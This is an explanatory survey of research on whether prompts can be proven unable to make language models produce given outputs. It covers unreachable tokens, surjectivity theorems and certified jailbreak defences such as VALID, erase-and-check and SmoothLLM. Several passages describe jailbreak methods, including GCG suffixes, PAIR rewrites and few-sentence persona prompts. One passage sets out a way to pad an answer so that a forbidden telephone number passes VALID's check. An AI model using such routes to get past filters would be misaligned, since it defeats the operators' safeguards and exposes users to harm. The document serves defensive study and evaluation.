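The last step of a language model allows a proof that doesn't depend on the number of layers. After all the layers have run, the model has a final vector h. Each token t has a weight vector w_t, and the model takes the dot product of h and w_t to get the token's score, or logit. The prompt can affect these scores only through h. If no possible h gives a token the highest score, then no text or soft prompt of any length can either.

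Such tokens can exist because a vocabulary has more tokens than the final vector has entries. A translation model might have 30,000 tokens but final vectors with 1,024 entries. Suppose one token's weight vector is a weighted average of some others, as a point inside a triangle is a weighted average of the corners. Its score is then the same weighted average of their scores. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so for every h some other token scores at least as high.

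Some models also add a fixed amount b_t to each token's score, which complicates the geometry. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, handle this with an exact test. A linear programme, a standard method for finding a point that satisfies many linear conditions at once, looks for an h such that

(w_i − w_t)·h + (b_i − b_t) < 0 for every other token i

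If no such h exists, token t can never be the top choice. If one does exist, there may still be no prompt that produces it, so the test cannot prove that a token is reachable. Grivas and colleagues also assumed that every entry of h lies between −100 and 100, which they checked for two of the models.

They tested seven language models, including GPT-2 and BERT, and found no such tokens. Among 143 translation models, 13 had some. Most were single characters or strings of odd symbols, and only two were word stems: "erecti" and the Russian for "preliminary". In a simulation with random weights and 10,000 tokens, they expected none once the vectors had more than about 30 entries. Current models have thousands of entries per vector, so an evaluator is unlikely to find many.

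*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) goes further and argues that using vectors with fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens does not restrict which token can rank first. This is compatible with the findings of Grivas and colleagues, who tested weights produced by training. Short vectors do not make unreachable tokens inevitable, because a designer could arrange the weight vectors on the surface of a sphere, where none is an average of the others. Training may still leave a token's vector in a position where that token can never rank first.

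An outside evaluator may also be able to run this kind of test. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes how to identify unreachable tokens from a commercial service's outputs, without access to the weights.

Proving that a token is unreachable does little to rule out dangerous content, because the model can usually write the same word with other tokens. The token can also still appear under sampling, though its probability can never exceed one half because some other token is always at least as likely. The digits of a telephone number are unlikely to be unreachable because they are so common.

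The final vector is also subject to a stricter constraint. Most models rescale it to a fixed length just before computing the scores, which places it on a sphere, and the weights then stretch that sphere into an ellipsoid. As Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) explain in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, the scores of virtually every widely used model therefore lie on an ellipsoid specific to that model, whatever the prompt. This puts almost all lists of scores out of reach, and the ellipsoid a list lies on reliably identifies the model that produced it. The constraint still excludes almost no text, because for any given token there is usually a point on the ellipsoid where that token has the highest score.

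### Checking every input to a small model

One can also prove a limit by making the set of permitted inputs small enough to check. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a method that can only run the model, without using its structure, must in the worst case try every permitted input. They propose converting a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that mathematicians know how to analyse. But the conversion starts by evaluating the network on all strings up to a chosen length, and the automaton only approximates the results.

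In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) studied a four-layer version of GPT-2 that plans the steps for manufacturing a part. The model has a vocabulary of 53 tokens, and its input is one of only 7,840 possible part descriptions. Under greedy decoding, running the model once on each description would settle any question about its outputs. Spieker and colleagues wanted limits that also hold under sampling.

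For each input, their program builds a tree of possible answers. It follows every next token with a probability of at least 0.5% and puts the remaining probability in a "low probability" bin. It also cuts off branches that have become very unlikely or too long. The true probability of a given kind of answer is at least the total probability of such answers in the tree, and at most that total plus the probability in the bin and the cut branches. This gives a certified interval, but only for one input at a time.

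In the best-trained version of the model, the complete plans in the tree had a combined probability of 97.4% on average across 1,176 test parts. None of them put the manufacturing phases in the wrong order. Spieker and colleagues warn that this does not certify that there are no violations, because they could be in the part that the program cut off. An evaluator can certify only that a misordered plan has an average probability of at most 2.6%. Following much less likely tokens reduced the cut-off share only to about 1.9% on a sample of 200 parts, while an evaluator might want a bound of one in ten million for a dangerous output.

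The method slows down quickly on larger models. On a chemical formula model with 87 million weights and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, each prompt took almost nine minutes on a laptop, and the program followed answers for at most 20 tokens. At that rate, checking every two-token prompt would take about 120 years, and every three-token prompt more than 300,000 years.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses a solver, a program that either proves a statement for every permitted input or returns a counterexample. The smallest test case is a transformer with about 8,000 weights and 32 tokens, which learned to choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket. Each task has 128 possible inputs, so running the model on all of them is enough to check its answers. The solver also proves that the choice stays the same under every small change to the final vector, which running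 the model cannot show because there are infinitely many such changes.

Somani then verified a circuit, a selected set of connections with the rest removed, in a model the size of GPT-2. The circuit has three connections and chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. In about 67 seconds, the solver confirmed that the circuit chooses correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Somani first had to change the attention formula, remove the steps that rescale vectors, and replace the relevant attention component with a short program that a person can read. The proof applies to this rebuilt circuit, and the solver found a counterexample outside the list. For the closely related task of choosing brackets, a circuit that matched exactly needed all 144 of the model's attention components. Scale is therefore only part of the difficulty, because a behaviour that seems simple may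 have no small mechanism to verify.

### The claim a proof supports

If one of these methods fails to prove a limit, the result is inconclusive, because the output may be reachable or the bound may be too loose. Stambler and colleagues' algorithm therefore returns either "Overwhelmed" or "Inconclusive".

A report of a successful proof has to state exactly what the proof covers. Somani's proofs cover a version of the circuit that uses exact arithmetic. Real hardware rounds its numbers, so Somani separately checked that the two agree. Further training changes the weights, so the guarantee no longer holds.

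For a full-sized chatbot, the test for unreachable tokens may let an evaluator conclude that, with the tested weights and greedy decoding, no input of any length makes the model choose a particular token. For a small model and a short list of inputs, an evaluator can put an upper limit on the probability that the model gives a forbidden answer, including a whole answer rather than a single token, to each input. None of these methods can show that no input of any length makes a full-sized chatbot produce a telephone number or a recipe for a poison.

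## Proofs that almost any output can be reached

Even with better proof methods, an evaluator could not always prove an upper bound, because some prompters can make the model produce the output in question. Several theorems show that a suitable prompt exists for almost any output, and the most general of them holds for a model of any size with any weights. But most of these theorems assume the prompter can input any vectors, while a chatbot's user can only send text.

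### Why free vectors can reach everything

A function is surjective if every possible output comes from at least one input. Doubling is surjective on the real numbers because every real number is twice some other real number or itself, but squaring is not, because no real number squared gives −1. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) ask which components of a transformer are surjective when their inputs and outputs are vectors.

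Most current models are built from blocks of the same form. A block normalises the incoming vector x, which brings its length within fixed limits, and passes the result N(x) through a component f, such as attention. It then adds the outcome to the original vector through the residual connection. The block therefore computes g(x) = x + f(N(x)). Jiang and Haghtalab prove that g is surjective for every continuous f. Take any target vector y:

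1. The length of N(x) never exceeds a fixed limit, so the length of f(N(x)) never exceeds some number M, whatever x is.
2. The prompter needs an x for which x + f(N(x)) = y. This is the same as x = y − f(N(x)). Call the right-hand side F(x).
3. F(x) is never longer than the length of y plus M. So F sends every point of a ball of that radius to a point in the same ball.
4. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function that sends a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. At that point x = F(x), so the block turns x into y.

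For example, suppose x is a single number and f(N(x)) always lies between −5 and 5. As x goes from very negative to very positive, so does x + f(N(x)). Because this sum is continuous, it passes through every value in between.

The same argument works for a sequence of vectors. It also extends to a stack of blocks, because the prompter can work backwards from the last block to the first. The proof holds for any weights, so it still applies after any amount of safety training.

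Without the normalisation and the residual connection, the result often fails:

| Component | Almost always surjective? |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers alone | No |
| Feed-forward layers with normalisation first and a residual connection | Yes |
| Softmax attention alone | No |
| Softmax attention with normalisation first and a residual connection | Yes |
| Retention, a simplified attention without the exponential | Yes |

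"Almost always" allows exceptions, but they occupy zero volume in the space of weights, and training is very unlikely to hit them. A "No" means the exceptions occupy a positive volume.

Some outputs can be unreachable with ordinary softmax attention because it outputs an average. With two tokens, the first output depends only on the first token's vector, so choosing that output fixes the vector. To make the second output very large, the prompter has to use a long second vector. But for some weight settings, the second token's attention logit with itself falls with the square of that vector's length, so the weight on the vector shrinks much faster than the vector grows, and the second output stays within a fixed distance of zero.

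This also explains why surjectivity doesn't contradict the limit Bhargava and colleagues proved for one attention layer. Their layer has no residual connection, they cap the length of the prompt's vectors, and they read the output at the position of an imposed token. Jiang and Haghtalab let the prompter choose the vector at the position where the output is read, and the residual connection carries that vector through to the output.

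The result for vectors also applies to tokens, because a prompter who can produce any final vector can make any token rank first, apart from rare exceptions like those Grivas and colleagues found.

Jiang and Haghtalab tried this on GPT-2 with 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which the model cannot have seen in training, and 25 strings of random words. For each token of a text, a program started with a vector of zeros and adjusted it in 200 steps to bring the output at that position close to the target. It then kept that vector and moved on to the next token. The method worked for all 45 texts, including a 37-word news sentence, and took about ten seconds per token.

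The program got these sentences from GPT-2 in an unusual way, by supplying a new free vector for every token and reading off one token at each position. Each vector has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2, while choosing one token from the vocabulary takes only about 16 bits, so the prompt carried far more information than the sentence. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that people should be careful about treating an output as evidence of what a model was trained on, especially when the input was unusual. That seems right, and it applies equally to evidence about what a model can do.

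### What changes when the prompt is text

Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks through text prompts. Someone writing a text prompt can choose only among the fixed vectors that represent tokens. The model also generates its answer one token at a time, so after the first token its own output fills the position where the attacker would need a freely chosen vector.

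They prove a limit for a simplified version of this process, in which the model's final vector becomes the next input directly. Normalisation caps how much each block can add to a vector, so the whole stack can move a vector by at most some distance C. The second output starts from the first, so it must lie within C of it. No prompt of any length, even one made of free vectors, can produce two outputs further apart than that, so no transformer of this form is surjective over two steps.

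This upper bound holds at any depth, unlike most of the proofs in the previous section. But it rules out vectors, and it is hard to turn into a limit on text. A real model picks a token and feeds in that token's starting vector, so by the same reasoning the next final vector lies within C of that starting vector. C has to be fairly large, because the network must turn the vector for one token into a prediction of the next. If the region within C of each starting vector includes, for every token, a point that favours it, the bound rules out no text.

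The position of the imposed text matters for the same reason. A chat service usually adds a marker after the user's message to start the assistant's turn, and the model predicts the first token of its answer at that marker. Even a user who could send free vectors would not control that position and could influence the answer only through attention. The surjectivity theorem then gives no guarantee, though the user may still reach many outputs.

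The guarantee holds again if new input arrives before every output. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that, for a robot controller that receives new sensor readings before each movement, almost any sequence of movements can be produced by some sequence of readings. This is more worrying for robots than for chatbots, because an attacker may know exactly which movement would do damage. However, the theorem allows readings of any size, while a real camera delivers only a limited range of values.

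Restricting inputs to tokens limits the internal activations a prompt can produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies activation steering, in which someone with access to the network adds a chosen vector to its internal activations while it runs. Text prompts can be listed one after another, so the activations they produce are a countable set of points in a continuous space. The paper proves that steered activations almost surely miss all of these points, so no text prompt could have produced them.

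The proof treats the distance between the steered activations and those from a given prompt as a function of the model's weights. This function equals its Taylor series near every point, and it is not zero everywhere. Such a function can be zero only on a set of weights with no volume, so an exact match has probability zero. The result covers steering vectors made in the usual way, by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from those on another. Someone could design a vector to match a given prompt at one position, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

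The theorem excludes only exact matches between activations, and many different activations lead to the same words, so it does not prove Mishra and colleagues' claim that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour. In their tests, long prompts full of examples got a model to answer requests it normally refused, as steering did, even though those prompts moved the activations further from the steered ones. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

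The theorem also assumes exact real numbers. If a vector has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, text prompts of about 4,200 tokens outnumber the vector's possible values, so the argument from volume does not apply.

Making a model misbehave by steering it therefore doesn't show that a text prompt could do the same. But the theorem doesn't give an upper bound on what text prompts can make a model do either.

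### Steering a network that has learned nothing

Surjectivity concerns one output at a time. Making a model compute a whole function is more demanding, because a single prompt must lead to the right output for every query that follows. A fixed network is a universal approximator under prompting if, for every function in some broad class, some prompt makes the network approximate that function as closely as desired.

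Researchers proved results of this kind before 2026, but for networks whose weights they designed for the purpose. Hsu and Lai (2026) point out in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that training is not guaranteed to find such weights or come close to them. Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025) note in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* that the suitable prefix in one of these proofs may exist without being learnable in practice. They also note that nobody had yet explored how well prompting approximates discrete functions, which would include any function from text to text.

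Hsu and Lai show that the weights don't need to be specially chosen. Their network has a single attention layer with random, untrained weights. They show that, with probability 1, some soft prompt makes it approximate any given function in a class that includes most functions without sudden jumps.

Their construction imitates a standard statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Suppose someone wants to estimate the temperature at a place x from n weather stations. Station i is at xᵢ and reports yᵢ. The estimator takes a weighted average of the reports, in which nearby stations count for more:

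estimate at x = Σ yᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²) / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

The bandwidth h controls how quickly a station's influence fades with distance. Attention computes a weighted average of the same form, so Hsu and Lai represent each station with one prompt vector.

The logits have to match the exponents in the formula. Expanding the square gives a term that depends only on x, which is the same for every station and so cancels from the numerator and denominator. The rest is x·xᵢ/h² − ‖xᵢ‖²/2h², a constant plus a term linear in x, which an attention logit can express here. Each prompt vector then has to satisfy a few linear equations that set its logit for every possible query and make its value equal to yᵢ. For a place given by three coordinates, there are five equations. A prompt vector with 256 entries provides 256 unknowns, and with random weights the equations are almost surely solvable.

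The query also attends to itself, which leaves one unwanted term. Hsu and Lai make the attention it gives itself as small as they like by adding a large enough constant to the logits of all the prompt vectors.

Longer prompts give more accurate approximations. For a reasonably smooth function on a surface, such as temperature on the Earth, the average squared error falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompt vectors, so halving the error takes four times as many vectors. In ten dimensions instead of two, it takes about 64 times as many. The vectors must also grow in magnitude as more are added, roughly in proportion to √n on a surface, although a wider network can reduce this growth.

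Hsu and Lai tested the method on a function defined on a sphere, and their prompts did almost exactly as well as the estimator. For this small network, the prompt mattered more than the training, since a trained attention layer without a prompt could not learn the function at all. With only the query to attend to, the layer can perform only a linear calculation.

A real language model differs from this network in ways that affect the proof. Hsu and Lai leave out depth, residual connections, causal masking and normalisation. Normalisation is a particular obstacle because it would undo the growth in vector length that the construction relies on. Jiang and Haghtalab's proof, by contrast, needs normalisation. The network also outputs a single number, whereas a chatbot outputs text. A prompter limited to ordinary tokens could not solve the equations, because the vocabulary offers only a fixed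 list of vectors.

Even where the theorem applies, the random network contains no information about temperatures. The prompt supplies every reading, one per vector, and the network only averages them. This fits with the proof by Meyer and colleagues that the number of arbitrary answers a prompt can make a model give grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. For a smooth function, a prompt can exceed that number only because each reading also helps estimate the temperature at nearby places.

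### Rare behaviours and long prompts

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove a result about text prompts. In their summary, if a model has any chance of exhibiting a behaviour, some prompt makes that behaviour likely. They use a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds, which scores every sentence from −1 to 1 for a quality such as politeness, to study how low a prompt can push the model's average score.

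The central assumption is that the model's distribution over texts is a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ writes badly behaved text and P₊ writes well-behaved text. The weight α is the share of the bad component before anyone has prompted the model, and safety training may make it tiny. The prompt then works as evidence about which component is writing. After a prompt s, the odds of the bad component are

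α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

A prompt that the bad component would be much more likely to write therefore shifts the odds towards it. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence written by the bad component multiplies the odds by at least e^β on average, where β measures how easy the two components are to tell apart. They also assume that the bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ after every prompt. Then there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

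(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

This is worrying because the number of sentences an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as the bad component becomes rarer. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at between 18 and 30 and β at between 5 and 20. With values of 20 and 10, for example, the bad component starts with a weight of about one in 500 million, yet for ε = 0.01 the formula gives 2.6, so three sentences are enough. If further training made the component a billion times rarer, the attacker would need only about two more sentences.

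Sampling a million answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one would add fewer than two sentences to the prompt the theorem requires in this example. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour helps more, because the required prompt length grows in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also count as evidence for the good component, which the user has to outweigh.

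Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so they used a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable as a stand-in. They then prompted the original model with text written by the copy. After about three sentences, the original began to behave like the copy, roughly as the formula predicted. The model's default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. A similar experiment with anti-immigration views gave comparable results.

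These experiments support the mechanism for opinions and manners in one family of models from 2023. They don't show that every rare behaviour works this way. The mixture assumption also requires more than a nonzero probability of the behaviour. For example, a model could write a harmful sentence 1% of the time whatever the prompt, in which case no prompt could make the behaviour more likely.

The theorem does not cover this model, because the model contains no bad component of the required kind. Its chance of writing ten harmful sentences in a row is 10^-20. A component that wrote only harmful sentences would produce such a run every time, so its weight α could be at most 10^-20. For a run of a hundred sentences the limit is 10^-200, and it falls towards zero as the runs get longer, so no positive α is small enough.

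So besides giving harmful text a nonzero probability, the model must become more likely to produce it when the context already contains some, and this effect must be strong enough that harmful text is no longer improbable after a long run of it. Language models tend to continue in the manner of their context, so the result is plausible for personas and attitudes. The theorem doesn't settle whether a developer could train this tendency away for some narrow behaviour, and that question remains open.

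### Whether the prompter can find the prompt

A proof that a prompt exists may not show how to find it. Brouwer's theorem, for example, guarantees a fixed point without giving a way to compute it. For GPT-2 this hardly mattered, because step-by-step adjustment found the vectors in seconds. That method works by changing a vector slightly and checking whether the output improves, but someone writing a prompt can't change a word slightly in the same sense.

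In one of Hsu and Lai's experiments, every weight in the network was random, and training a soft prompt by the usual gradient method learned nothing useful. Good prompts did exist, because those computed from the linear equations worked on the same kind of network. Hsu and Lai attribute the failure to the size of the random weights, which made the training numerically unworkable. An evaluator who had tried only gradient training might have concluded that the network could not be steered.

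The prompts of Wolf and colleagues are easier to find, but only if the attacker has a good source of examples. Wolf and colleagues prove, under a further assumption about how much the two components vary, that most sufficiently long texts from the bad component will work, so the attacker doesn't have to search for a special one. An attacker without access to that component needs a substitute, such as another model fine-tuned to behave badly.

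Jiang and Haghtalab accept that finding an input may be intractable in the worst case, but they don't think this should reassure defenders much, because an attacker needs to succeed only on some harmful outputs and may have a lot of computing power. Their warning is fair, but it supports caution about upper bounds more than the claim that any particular text can be reached.

### Reaching an output without having the ability

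A program that prints back whatever the user types (the identity function) is surjective, because every text is the output for some input, yet it contains no knowledge. Jiang and Haghtalab use this example to separate surjectivity from capability. They add that an attacker who relies on surjectivity must already know the harmful text in detail, so surjectivity can't be used to extract private information or weapons knowledge that the attacker lacks.

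For example, if an evaluator can freely choose one vector for each digit of the doctor's telephone number, there is almost certainly a soft prompt that makes the model output the right number, and another for each of the other ten billion or so ten-digit numbers. An evaluator who knows the number and finds the matching soft prompt has therefore learned nothing about whether the model stored it, and one who doesn't know the number can't tell which soft prompt is the right one.

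The text prompts of Wolf and colleagues have a similar weakness, because they consist of examples of the behaviour they are meant to elicit. This doesn't matter for insults, which anyone can write, but a prompt meant to elicit a secret would have to contain the secret.

An important exception is that an attacker may be able to force a harmless and familiar opening to an answer, which the model then continues with information the attacker did not have. Jiang and Haghtalab suggest studying how much of an output an attacker has to know to find an input that produces the rest. This would be a much better measure of danger than surjectivity, since it would count only what the model adds.

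### Which upper bounds remain possible

If a prompter can supply free vectors of any length at every position where the model's output is read, an evaluator should not expect to prove that a standard transformer cannot produce a given text. The exceptions are texts that require a token that can never rank first. More training or a system prompt placed before the free vectors would not help, because the residual connection still carries each vector through. Anyone who holds a model's weights has this kind of access, so there is little hope of proving that an openly released model cannot output a given text unless the claim also limits what people may feed in.

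Evaluators also can't assume that a behaviour is out of reach just because it is extremely rare under ordinary prompts. If the model contains a component like the one Wolf and colleagues assume, a few sentences of prompt can overcome a very low starting probability. Limiting prompt length could in theory stop such an attack, but by their estimates the limit would have to be a few sentences, which is too short for most products.

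None of these theorems rules out an upper bound on what text prompts of a stated length can do when the imposed text comes last, on which facts the model can output without the prompter supplying them, or on what someone can find with a given amount of computing power. If the weights contain no information about the doctor's number, a prompter who doesn't know it can only guess, and surjectivity doesn't improve the odds of one in ten billion per guess.

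## Building a limit that holds for every prompt

The surjectivity theorems concern a transformer on its own. A company that serves a model can surround it with software that controls what reaches the model and which of its answers reach the user. The whole system can then have a certificate, a proof that a stated limit holds for every input in a stated set, even if nobody can prove such a limit for the model alone.

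### A second model that never sees the prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, describe a system of this kind for products with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot for health questions. They call the guarantee domain certification and the algorithm VALID. It uses two language models. The main model is large and capable, and a clever prompt might make it write almost anything. The guide model is small, and the developer trains it from scratch on permitted material only, so it gives text on other subjects a very low probability. The system handles each request as follows:

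1. The main model reads the prompt x and writes an answer y of N tokens. The software records L(y|x), the probability that the main model gave to that answer.
2. The guide model reads the answer but not the prompt. It computes G(y), the probability that it would have written the same text itself.
3. The system shows the answer to the user if L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), where k is a threshold that the developer sets. The main model's probability may therefore exceed the guide's by a factor of up to 2^k per token, on average.
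4. Otherwise the system discards the answer and the main model tries again. After T rejected attempts, the system declines the request.

This rule caps the probability of every answer. On any one attempt, the user receives y only if the main model writes it and the system accepts it. If L(y|x) is above 2^(kN) × G(y), the system always rejects y, so the user never receives it. If L(y|x) is at or below that value, so is the chance that the user receives y on that attempt. Adding up the T attempts gives

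P(the user receives y, given x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, because the guide model doesn't take it as input. The cap therefore holds for every prompt, including soft prompts and prompts of any length. Unlike the theorems on single attention layers, it also holds for a main model of any depth.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a main model that gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.1. The guide model gives each token 0.05 if the answer is on topic and 0.01 if it is not. Suppose k is 2, which allows the main model's probability for each token to be up to 4 times the guide model's. It is 2 times as high for the on-topic answer, which the system accepts, and 10 times as high for the off-topic one, which it rejects. If the off-topic answer has 20 tokens and the system makes one attempt, the cap on that answer's probability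 is 4^20 × 0.01^20, or about 10^-28.

An attacker can't beat the cap by making the main model more certain of an answer. A prompt such as "repeat after me" might raise L(y|x) almost to 1, but that would be far over the allowance, so the system would reject the answer. The attacker's best prompt makes L(y|x) only as high as the system will accept.

### How tight the caps are, and what they cost

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. In the medical test, the main model was Llama-3-8B, and the guide model was about a fortieth its size, with 184 million weights. They trained the guide on about 200,000 questions and answers from PubMedQA, a biomedical research dataset, and then on the main model's own answers to such questions. The off-topic answers came from a general-knowledge dataset with its medical categories removed.

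When the threshold was set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic answers, 95% of off-topic answers in all three tests had a cap below 10^-10. In the medical test, the typical cap was about 10^24 times lower than the unprotected main model's probability of giving the same answer under an ordinary prompt.

A guarantee for a whole list of answers is weaker, because it depends on the answer with the highest cap. The system had to reject 15% of on-topic answers to bring every cap on the medical list down to 10^-5. Allowing up to five attempts roughly halved the wrongful rejections at most thresholds and raised the caps only fivefold.

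Emde and colleagues measured the loss of useful answers by counting a test question as correct only if the main model chose the right option and the system would also have accepted the correct answer written out. The PubMedQA score fell from 73.4% without a guarantee to 66.7% with caps of 10^-5 and 47.7% with caps of 10^-10. On medical questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, the system scored 37.1% with a cap of 1, which rules out nothing, and 14.1% with caps of 10^-10. The guide model had been trained on research questions and gave many correct exam answers a low probability. A developer therefore needs to train the guide model on material that closely resembles what users will ask for.

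Using the guide model alone would make the check unnecessary, but it would answer badly. On a simple sorting task, a small model trained only on permitted examples produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with more than 91% for the general model.

### A cap on each answer is not a cap on all of them

The evaluator's claim about the doctor's number limits the elicitation probability, which covers all the forbidden answers together, whereas VALID limits the probability of each answer separately. Emde and colleagues recommend caps of about 10^-9 for an example company that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. That works if only one answer is forbidden, but if the list has a thousand, the certificate allows about 300 forbidden answers a year.

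In principle, one can add up the caps. For answers of N tokens, the total is T × 2^(kN) times the probability that the guide model itself writes a forbidden answer of that length. With k at 2 and 20 tokens, the multiplier is about 10^12. To keep the total below one in ten million, the guide would have to write forbidden answers less than about once in 10^19 attempts, too rarely to check by sampling. Emde and colleagues call the sum intractable and instead use the highest cap on a finite list.

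The doctor's telephone number shows why the difference matters. Suppose each digit is one token. The guide model has never seen the number, so it gives each digit a probability of one in ten, and it starts writing a telephone number one time in a thousand. This makes G(y) 10^-13. With k at 2 and one attempt, the cap on the bare number is about one in ten million, which seems to be what the evaluator wanted.

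But the system compares totals over the whole answer. In the earlier example, on-topic text used a factor of only 2 per token out of an allowance of 4, so each token leaves a spare factor of 2. After 24 tokens of ordinary medical advice, the spare allowance is large enough for the telephone number to pass. A prompt that makes the main model end a paragraph of advice with the number could therefore succeed almost every time. This doesn't violate any cap, because the paragraph can be worded in an enormous number of ways, each very unlikely.

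A developer could make this harder by applying the threshold to every short stretch of an answer as well as to the total. The proof would still hold, because the extra checks only remove answers, but the system would reject more good ones.

### Certificates for prompts close to a known one

Other defences work on the prompt instead of the answer, and their certificates cover only variations on a prompt that someone has already identified as harmful.

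Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, start with a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Attackers can often fool such a filter by adding odd tokens to a harmful prompt. Their method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If the attacker added at most d tokens at the end, one of the versions is the original harmful prompt. So if the filter flags the original, the system rejects the extended prompt, whichever tokens the attacker chose.

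This certificate's strength depends only on how well the filter recognises plain harmful prompts, so measuring it requires no attacks. A filter based on Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts. A small classifier trained for the task flagged all 120 in its test set, although the true rate for similar prompts could be as low as about 97.5%. With up to 20 tokens erased, the Llama 2 version let through 97% of safe prompts.

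Covering inserted tokens that are scattered through the prompt takes more computation, because the system has to try every way of deleting up to d tokens. With the small classifier, allowing for six such tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who replaces or removes words, because deleting tokens can't restore the original prompt.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on averaging instead. The researchers noticed that a few random typos usually disable the strings found by GCG, an automated attack that searches for odd characters to add to a harmful request. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and collects the model's answers. A judge program decides which answers are jailbreaks, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

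The certificate assumes that the attack string is "k-unstable", which means that it fails exactly when at least k of its characters change. Counting the possible changes then gives α, the chance that the attack fails on a single altered copy. The chance that it fails on at least half of the copies is

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If α is 0.8, ten copies raise the chance of stopping the attack to 99.4%. If α is 0.4, ten copies lower it to 37%. Voting therefore helps only against attacks that a single altered copy would usually stop.

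SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. Against PAIR, an attack that uses another language model to rewrite the request in ordinary language, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Language models can usually read a sentence with a few typing errors, so there is little reason to expect attacks in ordinary language to be k-unstable. The errors SmoothLLM adds can also make answers to honest users less accurate. Changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's score on a common-sense test from 76.7% to 70.3%.

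### When the assumption comes from measurements

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked the k-unstable assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it did not hold. Attack success declined gradually as more characters changed and levelled off above zero. For random changes to GCG strings on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

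They therefore replace the assumption with a probabilistic one. An attack string is (k, ε)-unstable if it succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of its characters are changed. At ε = 5%, the curve gives k = 6, and they calculate that ten copies are then typically enough to stop the attack at least 95% of the time. For changes to a continuous block of characters, their curve levels off at 4.3%, so no k could support an ε of 1%.

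This assumption is more realistic, but the measurements don't fully support the certificate. The definition applies to each attack string separately, while the curve pools results from many strings. Suppose 95% of strings always fail after six changes and 5% always succeed. The pooled success rate is 5%, yet voting never stops the strings that succeed, and an attacker would look for those. One would expect the success rate to level off above zero if a few strings were this robust. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their curves may not apply to other attacks and models. The result is better described as a forecast for attacks like the ones they tried than as an upper bound.

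*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. Its system randomly alters copies of the prompt and then repairs each one, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it, so that the model receives normal text. The theorem covers any prompt, if the model refuses a single altered copy often enough. To stop an attack with 95% probability using ten copies, the theorem requires a refusal rate of at least 89% per copy. The paper calls this bound tight, but the exact formula for majority voting requires only about 70%. The theorem doesn't show that the model refuses altered copies of any particular attack often enough.

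On Vicuna, the best version of the system cut GCG's success rate from 95.2% to zero, but AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several jailbreak strategies, still succeeded 38% of the time. The repair step makes the system more useful. Vicuna's accuracy at following instructions fell only from 38.1% to 36.7%, compared with 19.8% under SmoothLLM and 19.3% under erase-and-check. Judging by the last figure, erase-and-check seems to reduce usefulness much more than Kumar and colleagues found with their own safe prompts.

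In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide tokens instead of altering characters. Their method shows the model the system prompt and other fixed text along with a random selection of the user's tokens. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. They also train the model to recognise harmful requests from such fragments. The certificate is meant to cover every prompt that differs from a given one in at most R of the user's tokens. It assumes the attacker can't change the fixed text, but makes no assumption about how fragile attacks are.

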